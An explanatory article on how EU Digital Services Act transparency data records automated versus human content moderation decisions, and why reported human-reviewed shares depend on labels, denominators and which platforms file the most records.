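# The shrinking human share of review in platform content moderation

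## How platforms moderate content and who publishes the figures

Content moderation is how online platforms find and act on posts that break the law or the platform's own rules. A platform can remove a post, push it down the feed, add a label or an age limit, cut off its advertising income or suspend the account behind it. The European Union's *Digital Services Act* (DSA), a 2022 law governing online services, defines moderation as activities "whether automated or not", so decisions that software makes alone also count as moderation.

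The DSA requires platforms to send records of the restrictions they impose to the *DSA Transparency Database*, a public collection run by the European Commission, the EU's executive body. In early September 2026, the database's front page showed 3.8 billion records from 367 platforms for the previous 180 days, with 43% of the decisions marked as fully automated. The total averages about 21 million restrictions a day. If people spent thirty seconds on each one, the work would fill roughly 22,000 eight-hour shifts every day, not counting posts that someone checked and left up.

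Several groups have an interest in the human-reviewed share, which is the fraction of a stated total, such as decisions or posts, that a person examined before the platform settled the outcome. A user who has lost an account wants to know whether anybody looked at the case. Regulators and researchers want to know which mistakes go unnoticed when nobody does. Moderation may also offer some early evidence on how people keep or lose oversight of work they hand to AI, since platforms have to publish figures on how much of the judging is now automated.

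### One post, from upload to appeal

Suppose a user uploads a short video of a street beating, with a caption that condemns the attackers. Platforms' systems differ, but they typically handle such a video in the following sequence.

Software first reduces the video to a short code, often called a hash or fingerprint, and compares it with a list of codes for known material. Platforms use such lists for material such as child sexual abuse images, terrorist propaganda and copyrighted films. A match can lead straight to a block without anyone looking at the new upload. A person made the decision earlier, when they judged that the original belonged on the list.

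The beating video is new, so it matches nothing. A classifier, a statistical model trained on examples that people have usually labelled, then scores how likely the video is to break a given rule. Staff set thresholds for these scores. If they choose 0.95 and 0.60, software removes anything above 0.95 with no person involved, sends anything between the two to a review queue, and takes no action below 0.60. People shape this step by labelling examples and choosing thresholds, but none of them has seen this video. The thresholds also affect the statistics. If staff lower the upper one from 0.95 to 0.90, software makes some decisions that reviewers used to make, even though users are posting the same things as before.

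The video scores 0.80 and joins the review queue, the list of items waiting for a reviewer. If the reviewer is a person, they are the first at the platform or a contractor to look at the post. The reviewer can read the caption, see that the user is condemning the violence, and choose between removal, a warning label, an age limit and no action. The reviewer can also be a language model, in which case the post is reviewed without a person seeing it.

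If the score had been 0.40, the video would have stayed up without human review, at least until a viewer complained. Article 16 of the DSA (Council of the European Union, 2022) gives any person or organisation a way to notify a platform of content they consider illegal. The notice should explain why, give the exact location of the content and, in most cases, include the sender's name and email address. Notices from trusted flaggers, which are expert organisations that a national regulator has approved, get priority. The platform must decide on each notice in a timely and non-arbitrary way and tell the sender the result. It may use automated means to decide if it discloses this, so it can resolve a notice without anyone reading it.

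If the reviewer removes the video, the user receives a statement of reasons, which sets out the restriction, the rule or law behind it, any use of automation and the ways to challenge the decision. The user has at least six months to complain to the platform free of charge. A person whose notice the platform rejected can also complain. The law does require human involvement at this stage, because platforms must decide complaints under the supervision of qualified staff and "not solely on the basis of automated means". That wording seems to allow software to do much of the work, as long as it does not do all of it.

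A user can also take the dispute to a certified out-of-court body, without first complaining to the platform. The body normally has 90 days to decide, or up to 180 in very complex cases. It charges users little or nothing, and the platform pays the fees if the user wins. The platform must engage in good faith but is not bound by the decision. A user who wants a binding ruling has to go to court, which is possible at any stage.

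### What sets a decision off, and the rule behind it

Published figures sort decisions by what prompted them. The Commission's reporting rules define an own-initiative action as a restriction that did not follow an official order or an Article 16 notice. A restriction prompted by a hash match or a high classifier score therefore counts as own-initiative. On a literal reading, the category is broader than automated detection, because it also includes removals that follow a user report about a breach of the platform's own rules, if the report did not come through the Article 16 channel.

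An order comes from a court or public authority in a member state and concerns specific items of illegal content. The platform must tell the authority what it did in response and when.

Under the DSA, a platform that hosts users' posts is not liable for illegal posts it does not know about, but it can lose that protection if it learns of one and fails to act expeditiously. A notice gives the platform this knowledge if a diligent provider could see that the post is illegal without a detailed legal examination. The DSA also bars any general duty to monitor what users post, so scanning every upload is largely the platform's choice under the DSA. A platform that scans in good faith does not lose its protection from liability for that reason alone.

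A platform may restrict a post because it is illegal or because it breaks the platform's terms and conditions, and the two sets of rules only partly overlap. The beating video may be lawful and still break a rule on graphic violence. Even when a notice alleges that a post is illegal, the platform can remove it under its own terms, and the reports count such removals separately from those based on law. The number of removals "for illegality" therefore reflects how often platforms chose that ground and is a poor guide to how many illegal posts there were.

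### Who has to publish what

Most of the European figures come from two public sources, both required by the Digital Services Act (DSA). Transparency reports give each service's totals for a period. The Transparency Database, open since 25 September 2023, holds statements of reasons for individual moderation decisions.

| Article | Who it binds | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | Intermediary services, except small firms | A report at least once a year on orders, notices, own-initiative actions, complaints and reversals, and on automated tools, with indicators of their accuracy and possible error rate |
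| 16 | Hosting services | A channel for notices of illegal content, a decision on each notice, and disclosure of any automation used |
| 17 | Hosting services | A statement of reasons to the affected user |
| 20 | Online platforms, except small firms | A free internal complaint system in which automation alone does not decide |
| 21 | Online platforms, except small firms | Information about certified outside dispute bodies and good-faith engagement with them |
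| 24(5) | Online platforms, except small firms | Submission of statements of reasons to the public database, without personal data |
| 42 | Very large platforms and search engines | A report every six months; for platforms, also moderation staff by language, their qualifications, and accuracy indicators by language |

The exceptions for small firms no longer apply once a service counts as very large. Hosting services include cloud storage, web hosting and online platforms. Online platforms are hosting services that also spread users' material to the public, such as social networks, marketplaces and app stores. The database collects statements only from online platforms.

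Some moderation decisions don require a statement of reasons. Article 17 exempts deceptive high-volume commercial content, which includes much of what people call spam, and cases where the platform has no contact details for the user. Official orders follow a separate procedure. The duty applies only to restrictions, so platforms issue no statement for a post that a classifier scored but did not restrict.

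The database also doesn't include the posts themselves, according to the European Commission's guidance. A researcher can see that a platform disabled a video for violence and called the decision automated, but cannot watch the video to judge whether the decision was right. Individual records drop out of the search tool after 180 days and the downloadable daily files disappear after 18 months, although the dashboard keeps aggregate statistics for five years. Anyone who wants to recheck an older finding in detail needs to have saved the files.

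A service counts as "very large" if it has at least 45 million monthly active users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. The European Commission designates these services individually. Its press release *Digital Services Act* (2023) announced the first 17 platforms and two search engines on 25 April 2023. By 6 November 2026, the Commission's list had grown to 25 platforms and three search engines. YouTube reports 416.6 million monthly users, while the gaming platform Roblox is just above the threshold with 46.6 million. Roblox joined the list on 31 August 2026, together with Reddit and ChatGPT, which the Commission classes as a search engine. Services can also lose their designation, as the adult site Stripchat did in 2025.

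### The common templates

For the first two years, companies largely chose how to report. Formats and content categories differed, and the reporting periods of the largest services depended on their designation dates. According to the European Commission's *Harmonised transparency reporting rules under the Digital Services Act now in effect* (2025), these inconsistencies made moderation practices harder to compare. To address this, the Commission adopted *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024), whose templates have applied since 1 July 2025.

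Very large services now report on the same two half-years, January to June and July to December, and publish within two months of the end of each. They fill in one machine-readable spreadsheet for the numbers and another for the explanations, using main categories that match those in the database. They report own-initiative actions on two sheets, one for illegal content and one for breaches of the platform's terms. Separate rows cover measures taken by automated means alone and measures taken without automation. Very large platforms count their moderators in full-time equivalents, listing staff and outside contractors separately, and count a moderator towards a language only if the moderator understands it at upper-intermediate level (B2 on the common European scale). The European Commission's *How the Digital Services Act enhances transparency online* records that the first harmonised reports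 came out in February 2026 and the second in August.

The templates also have rows for the accuracy, precision and recall of automated tools, terms the regulation does not define. Suppose, for example, that users post 10,000 items in a day and 200 of them break the rules. Software removes 150 items before anyone sees them, and 120 of those did break the rules.

- **Precision** is the fraction of the items acted on that did break the rules: 120 out of 150, or 80%.
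- **Recall** is the fraction of the rule-breaking items that the platform caught: 120 out of 200, or 60%.
- **Prevalence** is the estimated fraction of all content views that land on rule-breaking items. If the posts still up collect a million views and the 80 missed ones account for 5,000 of these, prevalence is 0.5%.

Accuracy, the fraction of all 10,000 items that the software handled correctly, is 98.9% in this example. It is high even though the software missed two in every five violations, because most posts were harmless and the software only had to leave them alone.

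The measures also require different data. To estimate precision, staff can recheck a sample of the 150 removals. To estimate recall, they must also estimate how many violations remain among the 9,850 posts still up, which means checking posts that nobody has flagged. Prevalence also requires a labelled sample, but it is drawn from views, so the result depends on audience size. One missed post that spreads widely can raise prevalence without changing recall. In the European Commission's templates, platforms report precision and recall as numbers in fixed rows. They have more freedom in how they report exposure to rule-breaking content, which goes in a free-text field, with the percentage of all views given as one example of a suitable measure.

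The platforms supply all of these figures. Very large services must undergo an independent audit at least once a year, and any provider may later publish a corrected report if it marks the changes and keeps the old version available. The European Commission's *Workshop on transparency obligations for content moderation under the Digital Services Act* (2026) describes a meeting on 2 December 2026 at which the Commission, the very large services and the national regulators discussed the format of the reports, the use of category labels, the quality of the data, and inconsistencies in how platforms apply the two instruments, the reports and the database. The participants said they were willing to cooperate on publishing the most accurate data possible. The Commission's account does not list the inconsistencies or estimate their size.

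## What counts as a human decision, and out of what total

The reports and the database also classify automation differently. The database has one field for how the platform found an item and another for how it decided what to do, while the reports have no row for cases that involved both a machine and a person. Checking a percentage from one source against the other therefore requires some guesswork.

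### The two database fields

Both fields come from Article 17(3)(c) of the DSA. It requires a statement of reasons to cover, where applicable, "the use made of automated means in taking the decision", including whether the decision concerned "content detected or identified using automated means".

The automated detection field takes "Yes" or "No". The European Commission's *API and Schema*, the technical guide for platforms that submit records, explains the field this way: "This indicates to us that decision taken in respect of automatically detected means." The sentence is ungrammatical, but its meaning is fairly clear when read alongside the law. "Yes" means that a machine found the item, regardless of who then decided what to do with it.

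The automated decision field takes three values: "Fully automated", "Partially automated" and "Not Automated". The guide lists these labels without defining them and refers readers to a separate page for more information. Its sample error message for this field mistakenly gives "Yes" and "No" as the only valid answers, which are the values for the detection field.

*Automated Transparency* (Kaushal, van de Kerkhof and colleagues, 2024) treats the detection and decision fields as two successive steps: finding content that breaks the rules, then choosing a response. On that reading, any answer in one field can go with any answer in the other. If a classifier flags the video of the street beating and a reviewer removes it unaided, the record should show "Yes" for detection and "Not Automated" for the decision. If a viewer reports the video and a language model removes it, the record should show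 "No" and "Fully automated". Using the detection field as an automation rate would therefore count the first removal as automated and the second as not automated.

"Partially automated" is the hardest value to interpret. It could mean that a machine proposed a removal and a person confirmed it, that a machine removed the post and a person later checked a small sample of such removals, or that a person chose the removal and software applied it in other countries. Depending on the reading, a person saw every partially automated case or hardly any. The 43% of decisions marked fully automated on the database's front page is therefore best read as a minimum for decisions that nobody reviewed, provided the platforms labelled them correctly. The other 57% cannot be treated as the human-reviewed share, because it includes the partially automated decisions.

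### "Solely automated" in the reports

The European Commission tells platforms to count measures "solely processed by automated means" in one row of its report templates and those "not processed by automated means" in another. The instructions do not define "processed". If the word covers software that only sends a post to a reviewer who speaks Slovenian, almost nothing on a large platform belongs in the second row. Otherwise, that row could include every case in which a person made the final choice.

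Readers have to calculate the number of mixed cases by subtraction. Suppose a platform reports 1,000 own-initiative measures, 600 of them solely automated and 100 not automated. The remaining 300 involved both a machine and a person in some way, so a person may have examined as few as 100 of the 1,000 cases or as many as 400.

The sheets for own-initiative measures also have a column whose heading and instruction differ. The heading covers measures taken "after detection with solely automated means", which is about how the platform found the item. The instruction covers measures taken "solely using automated means", which is about the whole process. If a classifier flags the beating video and a reviewer removes it, the removal counts under the heading but not under the instruction.

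Researchers who compare the sources have to choose how to count automated decisions. Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, checked the reports of eight large social media platforms against the database. They merged partially and fully automated decisions because platforms report automation so differently. Counting only decisions labelled "fully" automated would have put Facebook and Instagram at zero, although both described extensive automation in their reports. Merging the categories makes sense for finding contradictions between a company's two sets of figures. But the merged category only measures whether a machine took any part in a decision, so it can't show how often decisions were made without human review.

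### Hard cases

Even a platform that wants to label its decisions honestly will run into cases that neither the guide nor the template instructions settle.

For example, a reviewer might watch a propaganda video, decide that it is illegal and add its hash to a block list. Software then removes 50,000 copies over the next month. Nobody looks at the copies, so their removals seem fully automated, and a person has reviewed only one of the 50,001 removals, or 0.002%. The platform could reply that a person took the decision and software only carried it out 50,000 times. The law's phrase "in taking the decision" gives that argument some support.

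Whether a reviewer's judgement also applies to copies depends on the material. It does for a child sexual abuse image, because no caption could make a copy acceptable. But one user may post the beating video to cheer on the attackers, and a news outlet may post the same footage to report the crime. A reviewer who saw only the first post has not judged the second. It is safer to count copies as unreviewed and report separately how many removals came from matches with material that a person had judged.

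Account bans are hard to count. Suppose a reviewer reads ten posts, concludes that the account exists to sell fake medicine and closes it, which removes its 4,000 posts. This could count as one decision, or as 4,001 if each removed post counts too. A record in the database has a field for account suspensions and terminations and can also include a restriction on content, but it has no field for the number of posts affected. The templates also have columns for account restrictions, but no rule for the posts that disappear with an account. If the platform files 4,001 records and marks them all "Not Automated", the database will show 4,001 human decisions, although the reviewer read only ten posts.

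Trujillo and colleagues found that more than 75% of the statements from Facebook and Instagram in the second half of 2025 concerned accounts. The platforms entered these under the content type "other" because the database has no content type for accounts.

A reviewer may also give a case very little scrutiny. Suppose software proposes a removal and the reviewer presses "confirm" after four seconds, a pace of 7,200 cases per eight-hour shift. A person took part, so "fully" and "solely" automated don't fit. The platform would probably choose "partially", though it could argue for "not automated" because a person had the final say. It could use the same label for a decision by a reviewer who watched the whole video, since neither source has a field for the time spent or for how often reviewers reject the software's proposals.

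A high rate of agreement can mean either that the machine is usually right or that reviewers have stopped checking. A platform could find out which by planting known mistakes in the queue. If 50 of the 1,000 proposals in a batch are planted mistakes and the reviewer rejects only two of them, the reviewer has caught 4%, but all 1,000 cases would still count as human-reviewed.

In the last case, a language model replaces the human reviewer who handled viewers' reports of posts under the platform's own rules. If the model removes a reported post, the decision field should change from "Not Automated" to "Fully automated", while the detection field stays at "No" because a person found the post. If the model leaves the post up, the database has no record of the decision because nothing was restricted.

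The reports would capture that refusal only if the viewer had used the Article 16 channel for illegal content. The templates include a count of notices processed by software alone, whether or not the platform acted on them, but no such count for reports that content breaks a platform's own rules. When one of those reports leads to a removal, the templates classify the removal as own-initiative, although the database offers "Other type of notification" as a source. The platform may still describe all these requests as "reviewed", but they no longer belong in the human-reviewed share.

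### Five totals for one platform

Even if every label were correct, a percentage would depend on the total used to calculate it. On an invented platform, users publish 20 million posts in one day. Software flags 150,000 of them, and users report another 50,000 for breaking the platform's own rules, with one report per post.

Software restricts 130,000 of the posts it flagged, with no person involved. It sends the other 20,000 posts to reviewers with a proposed restriction, and the reviewers agree in 12,000 cases and leave 8,000 posts up. Software also closes 20,000 of the 50,000 user reports without action. Reviewers examine the other 30,000, restrict 8,000 posts and leave 22,000 up.

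In all, people examine 50,000 posts and the platform imposes 150,000 restrictions. The day's posts eventually receive 2 billion views, including 40 million after a reviewer has checked the post and left it up.

| Total | Size | Part that a person examined | Human-reviewed share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All posts | 20,000,000 | 50,000 | 0.25% |
| Views | 2,000,000,000 | 40,000,000 | 2% |
| Restrictions | 150,000 | 20,000 | 13.3% |
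| Flagged or reported items | 200,000 | 50,000 | 25% |
| Review requests from users | 50,000 | 30,000 | 60% |

The highest share is 240 times the lowest, and the staff and software did the same work in every row.

Most posts on a large service are harmless and don't need checking, so the share of all posts that humans review may look more alarming than it is. The total number of posts is still useful because it includes rule-breaking posts that nobody noticed, which the three totals listed below views in the table leave out.

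The share of views gives more weight to posts with large audiences. Here it is higher than the share of posts because widely seen posts attract more reports. To calculate it, a platform would have to link its records of views to its records of reviews. Prevalence also uses views as its total. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) puts the prevalence of adult nudity and sexual activity on Facebook at 0.07% to 0.08% in the second quarter of 2026, but readers cannot work out from a prevalence figure how many posts a reviewer checked.

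The only total available in the database is the number of restrictions. It leaves out the 30,000 posts that reviewers examined and left up, which account for 60% of their work in this example. Those posts include 8,000 cases in which a reviewer rejected the software's proposal, arguably the reviewers' most valuable work. The human share also falls when automated removals rise, even if reviewers do as much as before. If a wave of spam led software to remove another 300,000 posts, the share would drop from 13.3% to 4.4%. Whether the drop appeared in the database would depend partly on how much of the spam fell under the exemption for deceptive high-volume commercial content.

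The human-reviewed share of restrictions also depends on how a platform counts account bans. Suppose reviewers also ban 100 accounts with 400 posts each. If the platform counts only the bans, the share is 13.4%. If it also counts the 40,000 posts as human decisions, the share rises to 31.6%, and if it counts them as automated decisions, the share falls to 10.6%.

The total number of flagged items includes posts that reviewers left up, but the platform controls its size by setting the thresholds for flagging. If staff lower the threshold so that software flags 200,000 more posts and then clears them itself, the human-reviewed share falls from 25% to 12.5%, even though reviewers have done as much work as before.

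Review requests are a suitable total for measuring what happens when a user asks the platform to look at something. They leave out the 130,000 posts that software restricted on its own, without a request from the people who posted them. A platform could automate all the removals it makes on its own initiative and still report a high human share of review requests. The number of requests can also differ from the number of posts. Under the European Commission's rules, two notices about one video count as two notices, while a single notice that lists ten videos counts as one notice and ten items. If 500 people report the same video and a reviewer watches it once, the platform could report 500 human-reviewed requests or one human-reviewed post.

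A pooled percentage also depends on which platforms' decisions are in the total. In a sample of 131 million statements from ten days in November 2023, Kaushal and colleagues found that Google Shopping had submitted 52.2%, so any pooled percentage mostly described a single shopping service. In *The DSA Transparency Database*, Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci (2025) similarly objected that an early statistical analysis of automated moderation on social media mixed different levels of automation and drew more than 60% of its data from TikTok.

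The same caution applies to the 43% on the database's front page. The European Commission lists prohibited or unsafe products and consumer information infringements there among the three most reported violations. That suggests marketplaces and shopping services still account for many of the records, so the figure is a poor guide to moderation on social networks.

### Proactive rates

Some companies publish a "proactive rate", usually the share of restricted items that the platform found before any user reported them. On the invented platform, software flagged 142,000 of the 150,000 restricted posts first, for a proactive rate of 94.7%. Reviewers confirmed 12,000 of those flags, and software alone decided the other 130,000 cases, or 86.7% of all restricted posts. Describing the proactive rate as AI doing 95% of the moderation would credit AI with the 12,000 decisions that reviewers made.

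A platform's proactive rate can be much higher or lower than its share of automated decisions. If classifiers find every item and a person decides every case, the proactive rate is 100% and no decision is automated. The rate would be zero if users found every item, even if a language model decided every case. The rate may not even measure automated detection, because staff who search for a terrorist group's accounts also find posts before users report them.

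The own-initiative category is no substitute, because it also includes the 8,000 restrictions that began with a user's report.

A high proactive rate is also a poor measure of how much rule-breaking the platform catches. If another 500,000 rule-breaking posts stayed up unnoticed, the rate would still be 94.7%, because the total includes only posts the platform restricted. The rate can even rise when moderation gets worse. If the platform hid its reporting form and user reports led to 4,000 restrictions instead of 8,000, the proactive rate would rise to 97.3%, while 4,000 more rule-breaking posts would stay online.

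### What to check before trusting a percentage

Before relying on a quoted figure, a reader needs to know:

- whether it describes how the platform found the items or how it decided what to do with them;
- where the partially automated cases went, and what the platform means by "partially";
- what the total is, and whether it includes posts that someone examined and left up;
- whether one decision means a post, a copy, an account or a request;
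- whether "reviewed" means that a person looked before the platform settled the outcome, and how often reviewers overrule the machine;
- which platforms and dates the figure covers, and whether one service supplied most of the data.

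## What the EU database records about automated decisions

Most research on the Transparency Database, including some studies published as late as 2025, uses records from its first four months, when only the largest platforms had to file. The figures are out of date, but they show how each company chose to label its decisions, and several companies have hardly changed their labels since. The best source on recent practice is a May 2026 study that covers the second half of 2025.

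### The first year of records

*Content Moderation on Social Media in the EU* (Drolsbach and Pröllochs, 2023) examined 156 million statements that eight social media platforms filed between 25 September and 25 November 2023. The platforms marked 60.7% of the decisions as fully automated, 31.5% as partially automated and 7.7% as not automated. Software had found the item in 89.5% of all cases, and in 72% of those where the decision was marked as not automated. The sample excludes content posted before 25 August 2023, which skews it towards quick decisions, and these are probably more automated than slow ones.

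They also fitted a logistic regression, a statistical model of how each feature of a case changes the odds of an outcome, to see which decisions the platforms called fully automated. After adjusting for platform and month, the odds of a fully automated decision were 32 times as high when detection was automated. Compared with the mixed content type "other", the odds were about 1,160 times as high for text and 3.2 times as high for images, but about a third lower for video. Reasons for restriction were compared with "scope of platform service", a catch-all category that includes unsupported languages, nudity and prohibited goods. The odds were between 55 and 85 times lower for violence, pornography and illegal or harmful speech than for that category.

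This is roughly what one would expect if software decides routine cases and people decide the ones that depend on context. But the model has less useful data than its 156 million rows suggest. Facebook, Instagram and X never labelled a decision fully automated, so their records can't show which of their decisions were more automated than others. TikTok filed 64% of the sample, and 57% of what it restricted was text, so the very large figure for text may mostly reflect how TikTok handles text.

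The 60.7% has the same weakness. In their 2025 paper on the database's first 100 days, Trujillo and colleagues found that TikTok marked 92% of its decisions as fully automated. If that rate also held in the first two months, TikTok would account for about 92 million of the 95 million fully automated decisions in Drolsbach and Pröllochs's sample. The other seven platforms together would have marked about 5% of their decisions as fully automated.

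The 2025 paper covers 353 million statements, up to 2 January 2024, and keeps the eight platforms apart:

| Platform | Statements | Most common pair of labels | Share of its statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok | 184.8 million | Automated detection, fully automated decision | 92% |
| Facebook | 79.1 million | Automated detection, partially automated decision | 99% |
| Pinterest | 60.3 million | Manual detection, partially automated decision | 98% |
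| YouTube | 19.3 million | Automated detection, manual decision | 51% |
| Instagram | 8.1 million | Automated detection, partially automated decision | 93% |
| Snapchat | 1.1 million | Manual detection, manual decision | 74% |
| X | 0.47 million | Manual detection, manual decision | 100% |
| LinkedIn | 0.04 million | Automated detection, manual decision | 64% |

Trujillo and colleagues compared these labels with the companies' own transparency reports and found that the two often disagreed. Meta reported that software had automatically removed 46.7 million pieces of content on Facebook between late April and September 2023, or 94% of the total, and 75.1 million on Instagram, or 98%. But neither platform labelled any of its decisions in the database as fully automated. X reported that it had used automation for 36.5% of its 56,000 actions on content and 74.3% of its two million actions on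 accounts, but it marked every statement in the database as free of automation. In TikTok's report for September 2023, automated removals made up 45% of all removals of content other than ads, compared with 95% in the database. The reports and the database covered periods that only partly overlapped, but differences this large probably come from labelling.

The Commission's guidance may have contributed to the problem. An explanatory page says "fully automated" means that "the entire decision-process was carried out without human intervention", but does not define the process. Meta says that people check the accuracy of its systems, and it may count those checks as human intervention. Trujillo and colleagues disagree with that reading and propose that a decision should count as fully automated whenever no person dealt with the particular post or account, even if people built or tested the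 software. Their definition is also more useful to users who want to know whether a person looked at their case.

Social media supplied less than a quarter of the database in those 100 days. Kaushal and colleagues studied all the large platforms over ten days, 19 to 28 November 2023. Google Shopping, Google Maps, AliExpress and TikTok marked most or all of their decisions as fully automated, while X, LinkedIn and Booking.com marked none. Google Shopping's most common reason for a decision, at 37%, was a promotional overlay on a product image. It attached the same standard explanation to 99.5% of its statements. A large part of the automated moderation in the database therefore consists of software rejecting product images for things like sale banners, a very different task from judging political posts.

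*Trading nuance for scale?* (Papaevangelou and Votta, 2025) used 439 million statements from the same eight social platforms, filed between 25 September 2023 and 25 January 2024. It found that automated decisions tended to be faster. When TikTok restricted content only in France, people had more often found the item, and the median delay between posting and restriction was over 30 days. YouTube's median delay passed 100 days in some places. But platforms applied 99% of all decisions across the EU or the European Economic Area, so the comparison between countries rests on about 4 million statements. A restriction in one country often follows a complaint under that country's law, and such cases may be slow because someone has to complain first and someone else has to check the law. The correlation is therefore a poor measure of how much time human review adds.

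The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a US think tank, published *EU Should Improve Transparency in the Digital Services Act* in October 2025. The study covers a single day, 31 July 2024, the shortest period of the studies discussed here. Its sample contains 57.4 million statements, of which 97% involved automated detection and over half involved a fully automated decision. The total is more than four times the daily average in Kaushal and colleagues' sample, so either filing had grown a great deal or it was an unusual day. Nearly 90% of the statements fell under "scope of platform service". ITIF did not break the automation figures down by platform, so they are weak evidence about any one service.

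### The labels in the second half of 2025

The first reports to use the EU's common templates made a more systematic check possible. For their 2026 paper, Trujillo and colleagues collected all 630 million statements that the same eight social platforms filed between July and December 2025 and compared them with the reports for the same months.

TikTok marked 91% of its 169 million statements as fully automated, almost the same share as two years earlier. This time, its transparency report gave a similar proportion. Of the eight platforms' database labels, TikTok's are probably the easiest to trust.

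Facebook and Instagram filed 237 million statements and again marked none of them as fully automated. With partially and fully automated decisions combined, the figures in the database and in Meta's own reports were fairly close for Facebook and somewhat further apart for Instagram. The simplest explanation is that many decisions Meta reports as solely automated appear in the database as partially automated. If so, a reader who took "partially" to mean that a person had checked the case would be wrong about most of them.

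Pinterest filed 169 million statements, about two for every monthly user in the EU, and marked 99% of them as manual detection followed by a partially automated decision. In its transparency report, however, it put the share of solely automated measures very high. Both classifications would fit if a reviewer judges one image and software then restricts every post that contains a copy. Pinterest could call those restrictions partially automated in the database but solely automated in its report, because the report templates have no row for mixed cases.

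The age of the content also suggests that Pinterest applies each new judgement to years of old copies, since the median item was 372 days old when Pinterest acted on it. This is a guess that neither source confirms. If it is right, people looked at only a small fraction of those 169 million Pins.

X filed only about 220,000 statements and marked nearly all as fully manual. According to the dates in the records, it acted on practically every item on the day the user posted it. Trujillo and colleagues call this implausible, because reviewers would have had to learn of each post and judge it within a day. X also classed almost every item as synthetic media, the database's term for content such as AI-generated images. Papaevangelou and Votta had already judged X's early records unreliable for similar reasons.

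YouTube filed 49.0 million statements about advertisements that it had restricted on its own initiative, and its report counted 48.3 million, a difference of under 2%. Although the totals nearly matched, the shares of decisions labelled as automated were far apart. The researchers measured the difference with Cohen's h, which is zero when two proportions are equal and about 3.14 when one is 0% and the other 100%. The value for YouTube's ads was 1.5, which is what shares of 16% in one source and 84% in the other, for example, would give.

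### Why the counts disagree

The two sources also give different numbers of decisions. The table compares restrictions that the platforms imposed on their own initiative for breaches of their terms, which make up most of what these platforms report.

| Platform | Database | Transparency reports | Reports divided by database |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 183.87 million | 171.81 million | 0.93 |
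| Instagram | 53.09 million | 55.92 million | 1.05 |
| Pinterest | 168.57 million | 184.34 million | 1.09 |
| TikTok | 169.18 million | 258.69 million | 1.5 |
| LinkedIn | 0.15 million | 4.01 million | about 27 |
| Snapchat | 0.69 million | 19.79 million | about 29 |
| YouTube, without ads | 0.17 million | 29.95 million | about 180 |
| YouTube, ads only | 48.98 million | 48.25 million | 0.99 |
| X | none | 20.87 million | no ratio |

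Some of the gaps may be legitimate. Platforms' reports may include removals that are exempt from statements of reasons, so spam comments and fake accounts could explain much of the difference at YouTube and LinkedIn. Apart from its own-initiative statements about ads, YouTube filed only 2.9 million statements, so at least 27 million actions in its report have no matching statement, whatever labels YouTube used. If software removed most of that material, the database makes YouTube's moderation look more manual than it is.

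A platform's database entries and transparency report can also differ on what prompted its decisions. In the database, Snapchat attributes 1.76 million actions to Article 16 notices, while its transparency report counts 2,961. Snapchat may have filed ordinary user reports under the wrong heading in the database. But moving all 1.76 million actions to the own-initiative column would close less than a tenth of the gap between the two sources' own-initiative totals. Snapchat's parent company, Snap, replaced its report for the period with *European Union DSA Transparency Report (Version 2.0)* (2026) on 1 April, about a month after the original came out, so the exact mismatch could depend on which version a researcher uses.

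Late filing explains at most part of TikTok's gap of 90 million decisions. TikTok sent nothing to the database on 36 days of the half-year, and the median delay between a decision and its statement was 17.6 days. At the rate in its report, TikTok restricts about 1.4 million items a day, so a 17.6-day backlog would hold about 25 million decisions. Statements delayed from before July would also have arrived during the period, offsetting some of that backlog.

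X's database statements and its transparency report don't seem to count the same activity. The statements cover only illegal content that someone had notified, and X labelled none of them as Article 16 cases. The report lists 388,095 actions after Article 16 notices, in addition to the 20.87 million own-initiative ones. The database holds about 1% as many decisions as the report. Trujillo and colleagues gave X's database records the lowest possible quality score but rated its transparency report among the best, and they suspect that separate teams produce the two.

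For the eight platforms as a group, they found the reports more complete and consistent than the database. This is a problem for outside researchers, who need the database's individual records to study which decisions are made by people.

### How one large filer moves the total

Even if every label were correct, a percentage for the whole database would depend heavily on the platforms that file the most statements. Suppose a shopping service files 600 million statements in half a year, 95% of them for fully automated decisions, while all other platforms together file 400 million, 30% of them for fully automated decisions. Fully automated decisions would then number 570 million plus 120 million, or 69% of the 1 billion total.

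In the next half-year, merchants fix their product pictures and the shopping service files only 200 million statements. Every platform automates the same share of its decisions as before. Fully automated decisions now total 310 million out of 600 million, with 190 million from the shopping service and 120 million from the other platforms, so the database-wide share falls to 52%. If the shopping service had filed 1.2 billion statements instead, the share would have risen to 79%. The other platforms' reviewers did the same work in all three cases.

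If *w* is the shopping service's share of all statements, *a* its rate of full automation and *b* the rate for all other services, the database-wide rate is *wa* + (1 − *w*)*b*. If *a* and *b* stay fixed, changing *w* by some amount changes the database-wide rate by that amount times (*a* − *b*).

Platforms' shares of the statements in the real database vary a good deal depending on the period. Google Shopping filed 67.8% of all statements in the first 100 days, according to Trujillo and colleagues, but 52.2% in the ten days that Kaushal and colleagues sampled from the same autumn. With the rates in the example above, a shift of that size would change the total by about ten percentage points.

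The total has also changed quickly in 2026. The European Commission's search tool held 3.05 billion statements from the previous six months when the newest records dated from 19 July. Four weeks later it held 3.65 billion, a fifth more. The front page showed 42% of decisions as fully automated when the total was 3.71 billion, and 43% when it was 3.80 billion. At that size, about 65 million more fully automated records would raise the share by one percentage point. Maynard puts Google Shopping's filings at hundreds of millions a month in *From Aggregate Reports to Individual Decisions*, a 2026 blog post based on the Commission's monthly aggregates. At that rate, Google Shopping alone could file 65 million records in under ten days.

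Maynard describes Google Shopping as the source of the large majority of all statements since 2023. That doesn't quite fit with the current fully automated share of 43%. If Google Shopping still filed most of the statements and marked nearly all of them as fully automated, that share would be above half. Either Google Shopping has filed a smaller proportion of the statements in recent months, or it has changed how it labels them.

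The published share of automated decisions has fallen. ITIF put it at over half for July 2024, heise online's *50 million times right*, an early 2026 article on a Commission review, put it at half, and the database's front page showed 43% by September 2026. The fall could come entirely from changes in how many decisions each platform filed, rather than from a decline in automation. Checking this requires following one platform at a time. The Commission's free software provides monthly counts by platform and type of decision, and Maynard's dashboard, *EU DSA — Statements of Reasons*, makes them searchable from September 2023 onwards.

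### Estimating the human-reviewed share from the records

The data can be used to track one platform at a time if its labels are credible. If TikTok's labels are credible, people were involved in at most 9% of its restrictions in the second half of 2025, or about 15 million. The number of cases people reviewed could be lower, because "partially automated" does not necessarily mean anyone looked at the post.

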